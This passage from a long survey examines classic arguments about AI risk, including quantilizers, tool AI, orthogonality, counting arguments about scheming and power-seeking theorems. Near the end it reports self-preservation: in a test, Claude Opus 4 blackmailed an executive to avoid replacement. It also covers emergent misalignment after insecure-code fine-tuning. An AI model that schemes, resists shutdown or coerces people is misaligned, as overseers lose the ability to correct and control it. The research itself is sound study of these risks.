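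A satisficing AI, which stops once it reaches its target, could still be unsafe, because the first sufficient plan it finds might be drastic. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful design called the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the ordinary distribution, so the expected harm can grow by at most that factor. With *q* at one tenth, a quantilizer causes at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, while a pure maximizer has no such bound. Taylor's proposal shows that researchers at MIRI, the institute most attached to the maximizer, also looked for ways to avoid building one.

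Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more basic objection in May 2012. In a long critique of the Singularity Institute, he distinguished agents from tools. Google Maps is a tool, since it calculates and displays the best route but leaves the user to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a very powerful AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some purpose and then explaining the plan, its likely effects and the alternatives. He thought people would probably build such tools before agents, and that the institute had neglected this possibility.

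Yudkowsky replied a month later. He argued that Google Maps is safe because its users know what a good route is and can recognize a bad one, but that a much more capable planner would propose plans nobody could check in full. Each plan would have too many effects to list, so the planner would have to pick out the ones people care about, which is a large part of the alignment problem. He also objected that tool AI was far from an obvious idea, since earlier writers on advanced AI had not proposed it. If he was right about that, tool AI was a realistic alternative in 2012 but perhaps not in 2000.

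Later developments gave each of them some support. The chatbots that spread from late 2022 resembled Karnofsky's tools in that they answered questions and people decided what to do. But if a model can state which command to run next, a short program can run the command, return the result and prompt the model again, which turns the tool into an agent. Companies soon built such systems because customers wanted AI to do the work as well as describe it.

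Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed a third alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to grow as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Such services could design buildings, write software and even develop better services without forming a single agent with long-term goals. Critics replied that customers would pay for systems that pursue broad goals over long periods, and that many services working together might act like one agent anyway. Drexler underestimated how far a single general model would replace specialized ones. But companies run such a model as many separate copies, most of which work on one assignment and then stop, which is closer to his picture than to one maximizer with a lasting plan.

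### Preferences with gaps

The forecast also has a logical problem concerning the completeness axiom. The game theorist Robert Aumann suggested in 1962 that this might be the most questionable of the axioms. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the usual theorems do not show that an agent must satisfy completeness to avoid losses, because they either assume it or do not concern preferences at all.

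A woman has two job offers, one as a park ranger (A) and one as a translator (B), and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer B to a ranger job that paid slightly less (A−). But she may still have no preference between B and A−, because the jobs are too different for a small sum to matter. She then has a gap in her preferences, because she prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either version of the ranger job.

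This gap seems to make her exploitable. If she holds offer A and someone proposes a swap to B, she may accept because she has no preference against it. The same person can then propose a swap from B to A−, which she may also accept, leaving her with A− when she could have kept A. Unlike the academic's preferences, though, hers permitted each swap without requiring it.

Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing any option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Once she has given up A for B, the rule forbids switching to A−, so she keeps B and has lost nothing. This does not force her to act against a preference, since she does not prefer A− to B.

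This holds more generally if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she plans ahead. If the rule forced her to act against a preference, it would have to forbid some option X, because X is worse than an option A she gave up earlier, and leave her with Y, which she likes less than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Everything still available would then be worse than A, and someone who plans ahead would not have given up A.

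Gustafsson rejects escapes of this kind. He assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. A second woman who has the translator's job but was never offered A would face the same choice between B and A−, with the same future. Yet Thornley's rule forbids A− to the first woman and permits it to the second. Gustafsson defends the principle against people who would avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, and thinks the problems with their approach become clear once they work it out in detail. He concludes that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity.

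Even if he is right, his conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the forecast is about what AI systems will do. A program can easily keep a list of the offers it has declined, and loses nothing by consulting it. Nobody could then trade the program out of its money, even if a philosopher might call it irrational.

Some alignment researchers accepted Thornley's point but said it was not new. Every theorem has premises, they said, and a plain-English summary rarely lists them all. A more interesting reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. Such an agent is like a committee of two that accepts a trade only if both members agree. One trade would give the first member 10 points and take 1 from the second, and another would do the reverse. The committee would reject both. But if the trades are equally likely to come up, and the members agree in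 advance to accept whichever one does, each can expect (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 points. From then on, the committee acts as if it were maximizing the sum of their points. This gives some support to the forecast, but only for agents that can make and keep such an agreement with themselves.

The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to train AI systems to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, in the hope that they would not spend resources on influencing the date. If capable agents tend to fill in gaps in their preferences, this safeguard may not last.

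### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a different objection in 2018. He argued that even if the theorems have no gaps, they rule out almost no behavior. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer of expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all the others. A rock is also a perfect maximizer under a utility function constructed the same way.

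The forecast is informative only if there is some limit on what the utility function can be about. If the function can depend only on the state of the world at some later time, for example, the twitching robot no longer counts as a maximizer unless its twitching brings about the preferred state. But the theorems do not impose this limit. Many people refuse to lie even when a lie would help them and nobody would find out, and such a preference about one's own actions can be consistent.

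Someone who expects dangerous maximizers therefore needs a separate reason to think that AI systems will have goals about the future. Shah thought there were plausible reasons, and the most obvious is commercial. People want AI to achieve results they do not know how to achieve themselves, so developers reward results. This is a better argument than the one from exploitation, but it depends on how people train AI, so it does not apply to every possible mind. It also allows systems to have such goals to different degrees. For example, a system could pursue a goal competently within an assignment and have no preferences about what happens afterward.

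### Testing language models

In the 2000s nobody could test the forecast on a capable AI. Language models have since made some tests possible.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 AI models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B, and each question was asked in both orders and the answers pooled. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

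Larger models came closer to the theory on every measure. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples would contain a preference cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. The utility larger models gave to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have chosen. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

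These results are better evidence for the forecast than anything available when it was made, but the method favours the forecast in two ways. First, a model that must answer A or B cannot decline to rank them, so the test for completeness measured how decisively models answered, which is not quite the same as completeness. Second, pooling the answers can create order that the separate answers lack.

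Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed that pooling a model's answers can change how it appears to rank moral principles. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using short stories about seven principles such as loyalty and sanctity. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. A single ranking of the principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and only 8 met a stricter standard that required the model to follow the ranking at least 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

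Thirty-six out of 60 is still far from random. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if coin flips decided each pair, a single ranking would fit only about one set of choices in 400. The models' choices do have structure, but much of it depends on how the question is asked, and a utility function should not depend on that. Wasson and colleagues also read each model's choice from the first word of its answer, before it could reason, so models that reason first might be more consistent.

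A consistent ranking might also have no effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first measured the models' preferences much as Mazeika and colleagues had, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each one was for.

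The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility did not change this, and neither did letting the models reason first on the essay task. The models could do better, since entries won 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to make an effort. When success would pay for something plainly harmful, entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no stated outcome.

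So these models' rankings described how they answered questions about preferences but did not motivate their work. A defender of the forecast could object that a sensible maximizer would not work harder for a prize from an obviously fictional sponsor. But the models did react to harmful outcomes that were equally fictional, although this may be a habit from training against harmful requests. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and preferences might affect behaviour in other settings, such as long assignments with real consequences.

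### The danger in terms of reward

The original worry may still hold even if the argument from exploitation is weak and current models are poor examples of maximizers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive it in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* without any claim about coherent preferences. They assume that the AI is competent at maximizing a reward and ask what happens if the reward is slightly wrong.

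In this model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but can only give the AI an approximation of them, called the proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the AI brought them about. The AI learns how its environment works and then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues measure the result against two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and does nothing useful or harmful. The second is the value of competently maximizing an arbitrary reward unrelated to what people want. This value is much lower, because a superintelligent robot with such a reward would rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold *t*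 between the two baselines.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain if the AI is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D / α

Here α is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this chance is highest. D measures how far the threshold t is from the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward. If *v* is that value plus a small allowance for its variation, then D = t log₂(t/v) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v)), in bits. Roughly, D reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. But the designer does not know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of about 1/α safe outcomes.

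In an invented example where *t* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If α is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. The requirement becomes hopeless only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or each outcome is extremely hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues think both are true in practice. In their example of an AI that maintains software for an electricity grid, one outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Describing it might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

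The theorem also relies on strong conditions. The designer must fix the proxy before the AI learns about its environment, and the AI must be fully capable of maximizing it. Most importantly, knowing the value of one outcome must not help predict the value of any other. Human preferences don't meet this condition, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most of them. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, and the researchers argue that the burden would still be enormous if similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. The main open question about the result is whether this covers how real systems generalize from examples.

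A third theorem is more encouraging. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy, optimized to a limited degree, does better than the ignorant policy. The AI maximizes its proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from default behaviour, much as a quantilizer stays close to ordinary actions. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. The theorem shows that a suitable setting exists but not how to find it, and staying close to default behaviour also limits how useful the AI can be.

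Companies usually freeze a model's parameters after training and then release it. Neither theorem covers such a model, which is not explicitly maximizing anything. The theorems also don't cover an AI that keeps learning what people want while it works, as in the assistance games that Russell and others have studied.

This work shows that, under the stated conditions, the danger follows from the ordinary mathematics of reinforcement learning and information theory, without the founders' argument about exploitation. The three researchers did not reach this conclusion independently, since they cite Omohundro and Bostrom and thank Russell for his comments. Their theory also translates easily into the founders' terms, so it is not irreducibly different in Soler's sense. The main change is practical, because the conditions are now explicit and people can check whether a given system meets them.

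### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Russell and Norvig's textbook attributes one of the best-known illustrations of the danger to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. In it, an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build bigger computers. It made a good example because the goal sounds harmless and nobody knew how much computation it would take.

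People have now given an AI almost exactly this assignment. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a staff member told an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a bound on how many of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Three months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organizations that maintain the checking software and its library endorsed it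 the day after the announcement. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", and gave up after more than 250,000 pages.

Proving the hypothesis therefore did not take a planet's worth of computers, and an AI could help without being the kind of system that Minsky imagined. The failed attempt is in some ways a closer parallel to Minsky's machine, which is dangerous because it has not yet succeeded and more resources might help. Claude was in that position in August, and it returned a smaller result. It treated "solve this problem" as a request with ordinary unspoken limits, not as a quantity to maximize by any means.

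However, Minsky claimed only that if a machine has this goal and nothing else matters to it, it will take whatever helps it reach the goal. Claude does not meet that condition, so its good behaviour cannot refute the claim. Alpöge also directed the work that led to the proof, whereas Minsky's machine acts alone and controls enough of the world to seize the rest.

Some of the founders' defenders say that the forecast only ever applied to AI that can pursue goals in the world on its own, at least as effectively as people do. Claude's proof does not test that version. But Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued from the general disadvantages of inconsistency, which also affect machines that cannot run a company or an army. If competence at hard problems tended to turn systems into maximizers, some sign of it should have appeared in a system that can help settle a question mathematicians had failed to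 answer for 167 years. A more direct test would need an AI that works for months without supervision, controls real money and computers, and has learned only from rewards for results.

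## The claim that intelligence and goals are independent

A machine that wants only to count grains of sand can obey every axiom of expected utility theory. The founders of alignment research claimed that it could also be extremely intelligent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after the mathematical term for axes at right angles. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

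The thesis draws partly on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything, including what is right and wrong, without being moved to act on that knowledge. Bostrom thought Hume's view supported the thesis, but he did not rely on it. He argued that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might plan very well without forming such beliefs.

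Bostrom also used an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that planning ability matters most to anyone trying to predict what a powerful system will do.

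### The view it was meant to refute

Yudkowsky at first believed that intelligence and goals were linked. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he recalls that in 1997 he expected a superintelligence to be moral, and wanted people to build one because the meaning of life was too hard for them to work out.

Bostrom disputed this on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to surpass human limits through technology. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his reply, Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked. He thought a superintelligence should be able to recognize good and bad but might not be motivated to act accordingly. He therefore wanted designers to give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival highly. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers would get the values wrong, and that an AI with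 too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive forever and forbid them to change, even to relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for the correct answers itself. Three months earlier, he had warned that any rule an AI could not have reached by pure logic would drive it insane.

In February 1999, Yudkowsky claimed a formal result: an AI would find its own goals whatever goals it started with. The AI considers two possibilities, that some goal has real value and that nothing has any. If *p* is the probability that something has value, the expected advantage of action A over action B is

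p × (value of A − value of B) + (1 − p) × 0

The term for the possibility that nothing matters is always zero, so it never affects a decision. The AI can act as if something is worth doing and try to find out what it is.

This argument treats value as a property of the world, like mass, which any mind that detects it will pursue. Bostrom kept returning to that assumption. He argued that intelligent action needs a purpose by definition, and that even a military commander with no emotions has to know what he is trying to achieve (Bostrom 1999). He added that people revise their lesser values by appealing to more fundamental ones, so they have no rational basis for revising the most fundamental. Yudkowsky objected that people do rationally revise their most fundamental values whenever they change religion, and that his own deepest value was now "do what is right". Bostrom thought this value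 had almost no content. Two days later he distinguished values from mistaken opinions. Someone who stops believing in healing crystals has corrected a factual error, and her values may be the same as before.

Yudkowsky changed his position gradually. By late March 1999 he said that his design did not depend on objective morality, and by September 2000 he was planning for a world with objective morality and for one without it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as something designers have to produce. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, says he finally abandoned his earlier view when he saw human intelligence, natural selection and a device in his unfinished science fiction story as three examples of the same kind of process, one that forces the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process would steer towards whatever its utility function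 specified. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with computers that had no programs to run.

Yudkowsky's early view was about every possible superintelligence, so a single counterexample would be enough to refute it. Bostrom therefore limited the orthogonality thesis to what is logically possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's later view, contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" theories, such as the view that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on this goal and reject it as stupid. The entry adds that the thesis implies nothing about which AIs human researchers would want to build. A commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, a LessWrong post, remembers the belief that smarter AI would necessarily be good as "surprisingly popular at the time".

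The choice of which opposing claim to rebut also affected later defences. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute defended a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to their own intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that he argued only against an unnecessarily strong claim, that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a small set of goals.

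Bostrom's reasons for the view itself came from ordinary moral philosophy, though, rather than from the opponent. He already held it in 1998, while Yudkowsky rejected it. Many philosophers would have given the same answer to anyone who claimed that intelligence guarantees goodness, so the idea was probably close to inevitable once somebody had made that claim. The emphasis on possibility depended more on what the first optimists happened to say. If they had said that an AI would pick up human values from the material it learned from, arguing that a paperclip maximizer is possible would have been a poor reply, and the discussion would have had to be about learning.

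### Possible, typical and likely

People have used the thesis to support three different claims. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with alien goals could exist. It requires only Bostrom's definition of intelligence and that the description of such an agent contain no contradiction. The majority claim is that most possible minds have alien goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no meaning until they are weighted. Simple, strange goals will be common if short computer programs get the most weight, but rare if goals are weighted by how often they appear in human writing. The training claim is that the methods people use will tend to produce alien goals. It requires premises about learning algorithms, data, and what developers notice and correct.

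Only the training claim bears on the systems that people build. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) similarly argue, following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that human intentions, data and training procedures will constrain which goals future systems have, so a fact about typical goals may not apply to them.

The majority claim cannot replace the missing premises. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, illustrated this in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. If a plane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations have at least one open. This is no reason to expect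 an open window on a flight, because engineers do not choose designs at random.

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This claim about what is easier to build is easily confused with the thesis that intelligence and goals are independent, which doesn't support it. The claim was reasonable if programmers would have to write the goal out in code. But companies now train models on human text, and the resulting systems can discuss human values in detail and usually act accordingly. It is far from obvious how anyone would train a model to care only about pi.

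Arbital also states a stronger version, that pursuing a strange goal need not involve any difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. *Orthogonality is expensive*, another LessWrong post, disputes this for the systems people can build. It argues that cleanly separating goals from abilities reduces performance, so humans and neural networks separate them only partly.

### Two notions of intelligence

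The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The first step of the case is that AI will become dangerous because it will surpass people in general intelligence, the ability that gave humans their power over other animals. The second step is that such an AI may have any goal, because intelligence is compatible with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept the second step if intelligence is only skill at finding means to a goal. But they say that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them, and that a system with this ability would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal.

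Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without any such moral self-examination. They also point out that the case for risk doesn't need a single notion of general intelligence. An AI would be dangerous if it were good enough at tasks that help it gain power, such as persuasion, weapons design or making money on the stock market.

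This reply seems right about the possibility claim. An AI needs to understand moral reasoning to predict what people will do, but it can understand the reasoning without finding it persuasive. Müller and Cannon's objection has more force against the idea that an AI's final goal is fixed from the start. Nobody can write out human values in full, so an AI would have to learn them, and it might well reconsider a vague goal while learning what that goal requires. Whether it would end up with better or worse values depends on how it learns.

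### Learning goals and abilities together

Garfinkel accepts the possibility claim and thinks it answers newspaper columnists who assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would reject a goal like making paperclips. But he objects to a picture of AI development that often accompanies the claim. In this picture, AI systems become steadily more intelligent while researchers work separately on which goals to give them, and disaster follows if the researchers don't finish in time.

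In practice, he argues, the same changes usually give a system both its goals and the ability to achieve them. A thermostat, for example, has a metal strip that bends with heat and cuts off the current. The strip makes the thermostat behave as if it wanted a steady temperature and lets it maintain one. A system trained by reinforcement learning starts out acting almost at random, so ascribing a goal to it makes no sense. As it receives more feedback, it begins to look as if it is trying to do something and gets better at doing it.

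His main example is a robot that cleans houses. If a developer rewards it for removing dust, it will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions. The developer will notice this long before the robot becomes superintelligent, and cannot sell it without a better way of conveying what people want. Useful AI therefore depends on progress in alignment research, which makes the deadline less of an independent threat.

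Garfinkel considers several replies himself. The consequences of a city plan are much harder to judge than the state of a living room, so an AI planner might seem good enough to deploy and still be subtly wrong. Somebody might deliberately build a system with a narrow and destructive aim. And a system might behave well throughout training, then competently pursue something else in a new situation. Søren Elverlin, who runs an AI safety reading group, complained in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacks do not appear in Bostrom's book. Garfinkel's examples also vary in strength. He cites the chess computer Deep Blue, but faster hardware improved its play without changing its goal.

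Language models fall somewhere between the two pictures. They acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text, and developers shape their behavior in later training. That order resembles the separation Garfinkel rejects, but his commercial point held up well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Much of what customers regarded as ability came from training the model to do what they meant.

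### Counting arguments

Some researchers have tried to get from the majority claim to the training claim by a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the pattern as follows. If we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later. On this argument, almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to behave well in training, since good behaviour helps it survive to pursue that goal, but comparatively few goals are the ones its developers intended. A system that performs well in training might therefore be more likely to be a schemer than not.

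In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning implies neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has to label 20 pictures as cats or dogs, and sees the correct labels for only 10. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the other 10, all consistent with the labels it has seen. Only 11 of them get at least nine right. If we went by counting alone, we would expect the network to do no better than chance on new pictures. Trained networks do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

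Defenders made two replies. The first was that networks that memorize their training data and fail on new cases had been a real problem, which researchers worked for years to avoid. Someone who relied on the counting argument before that work would have been right to worry, and alignment may now be at that earlier stage. The second was that a sensible count gives more weight to the solutions that training favours, such as simple ones, and that schemers might still outweigh the alternatives. Carlsmith's own version of the argument was tentative in this way.

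The second reply concedes the main point. Once we weight the solutions by how likely training is to find them, the conclusion depends entirely on those weights, which are exactly what the training claim is about. Belrose and Pope's title is still too strong, because if many different goals would produce identical behaviour in training, we cannot tell from good behaviour in training alone which of them a system has.

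Evolution provides another argument for the training claim. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares emphasized this analogy in a 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes them for using it in place of evidence and a testable theory. Evolution is at least a real case in which people's motives differ from what was selected for. But our ancestors never saw a description of what evolution was selecting for, and developers can inspect a model's behaviour and change the training when they dislike what they find.

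### Reward need not become the goal

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that people misunderstand what a reward does. Reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The network may never represent the reward, let alone have it as a goal, much as a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may just acquire the habit of sitting.

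If Turner is right, a system that has learned from rewards would try to seize control of the computer that issues them only if it thought of doing so and training had strengthened that kind of thinking. This would weaken arguments that start by assuming an AI maximizes its reward, including the theorems of Marklund and colleagues. Developers still could not assume that rewarding a behaviour instils the goal they intended.

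In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin. It had kept its abilities but pursued a goal nobody intended, which is the kind of failure Garfinkel's critics have in mind. Yet the unintended goal was closely related to the training. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 percent of the training levels made the error much rarer.

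### From strange goals to danger

A strange goal is not dangerous in itself. An AI that wanted to count grains of sand might do so without harming anyone. To argue that strange goals were dangerous, the founders also needed instrumental convergence, the premise that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means.

Omohundro set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives*. He warned that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety, because each would help it win more games. He called such tendencies drives and expected them in any advanced AI unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom disliked the word because people have no "drive" to file their tax returns, even though filing them serves most of their goals. In his version, many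 intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent with a goal for next year can do more about it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. Bostrom thought that an agent has an even more basic reason to protect its goals. He had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that someone whose top goal is X will not willingly become someone who wants Y, since X would then be less likely to come about. That paper presented this as good news, because a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it also means that a superintelligence given the wrong goal would try to keep it. Bostrom also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal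 of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it.

Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a small example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the agent must stay on to get the highest reward. Three quarters of the assignments therefore favour avoiding shutdown, whatever the four rewards are. If staying on led to a thousand outcomes, the share would be 99.9 percent. The theorems extend this reasoning to larger environments in which one choice keeps open every option that another does, and more.

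The result is valid, but it counts every assignment of rewards equally, so it has the same weakness as the other counting arguments. It also applies to an agent that acts optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended it to many other ways of making decisions, as long as small changes can redirect them towards enough different outcomes. Turner has since warned against using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do.

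The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking which choices a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open. He found no general bias towards the other items, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that convergence at best weakly supports Bostrom's fears. Bales and colleagues note that Gallow's negative results have the same limitation as the arguments he criticizes, because real AI systems will not have random desires.

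David Thorstad, another philosopher, has criticized both the theorems and the conclusions people draw from them. His most useful distinction is between finding some power helpful and seeking enough of it to disempower humanity. Bales and colleagues observe that an AI that proves theorems could use money to rent computers. That doesn't mean it would rob a bank, let alone fight a war, since it could lose the war and be unable to prove any theorems. The conclusion that an AI would try to disempower humanity requires an agent that is strong enough to expect victory, cares about nothing that victory would destroy, and is never satisfied with what it has. The last two conditions come from the picture of an AI as an expected-utility maximizer, so the doubts about that picture also apply to instrumental convergence.

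Some models have nevertheless behaved much as Omohundro predicted. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of trials. The researchers had deliberately given the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is also unclear whether the model worked out that it needed to survive or was continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine.

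### Insecure code

Researchers found the best evidence on how training shapes a language model's conduct by accident. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported on a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI.

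The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to cure boredom. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20 percent of the time. For example, it praised AI enslaving humans and suggested dangerous drugs to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

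Two controls help explain the change. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone therefore cannot account for the change, which depended on the assistant apparently deceiving someone who trusted it.

Later work found the effect in many models and with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice. In January 2026 Betley and colleagues published an extended study in *Nature*, in which the most affected models gave misaligned answers in up to 50 percent of cases. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn only the narrow habit if the training penalizes changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, a general shift towards malice was the more efficient and stable solution. Experts surveyed beforehand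 had failed to predict the original result.

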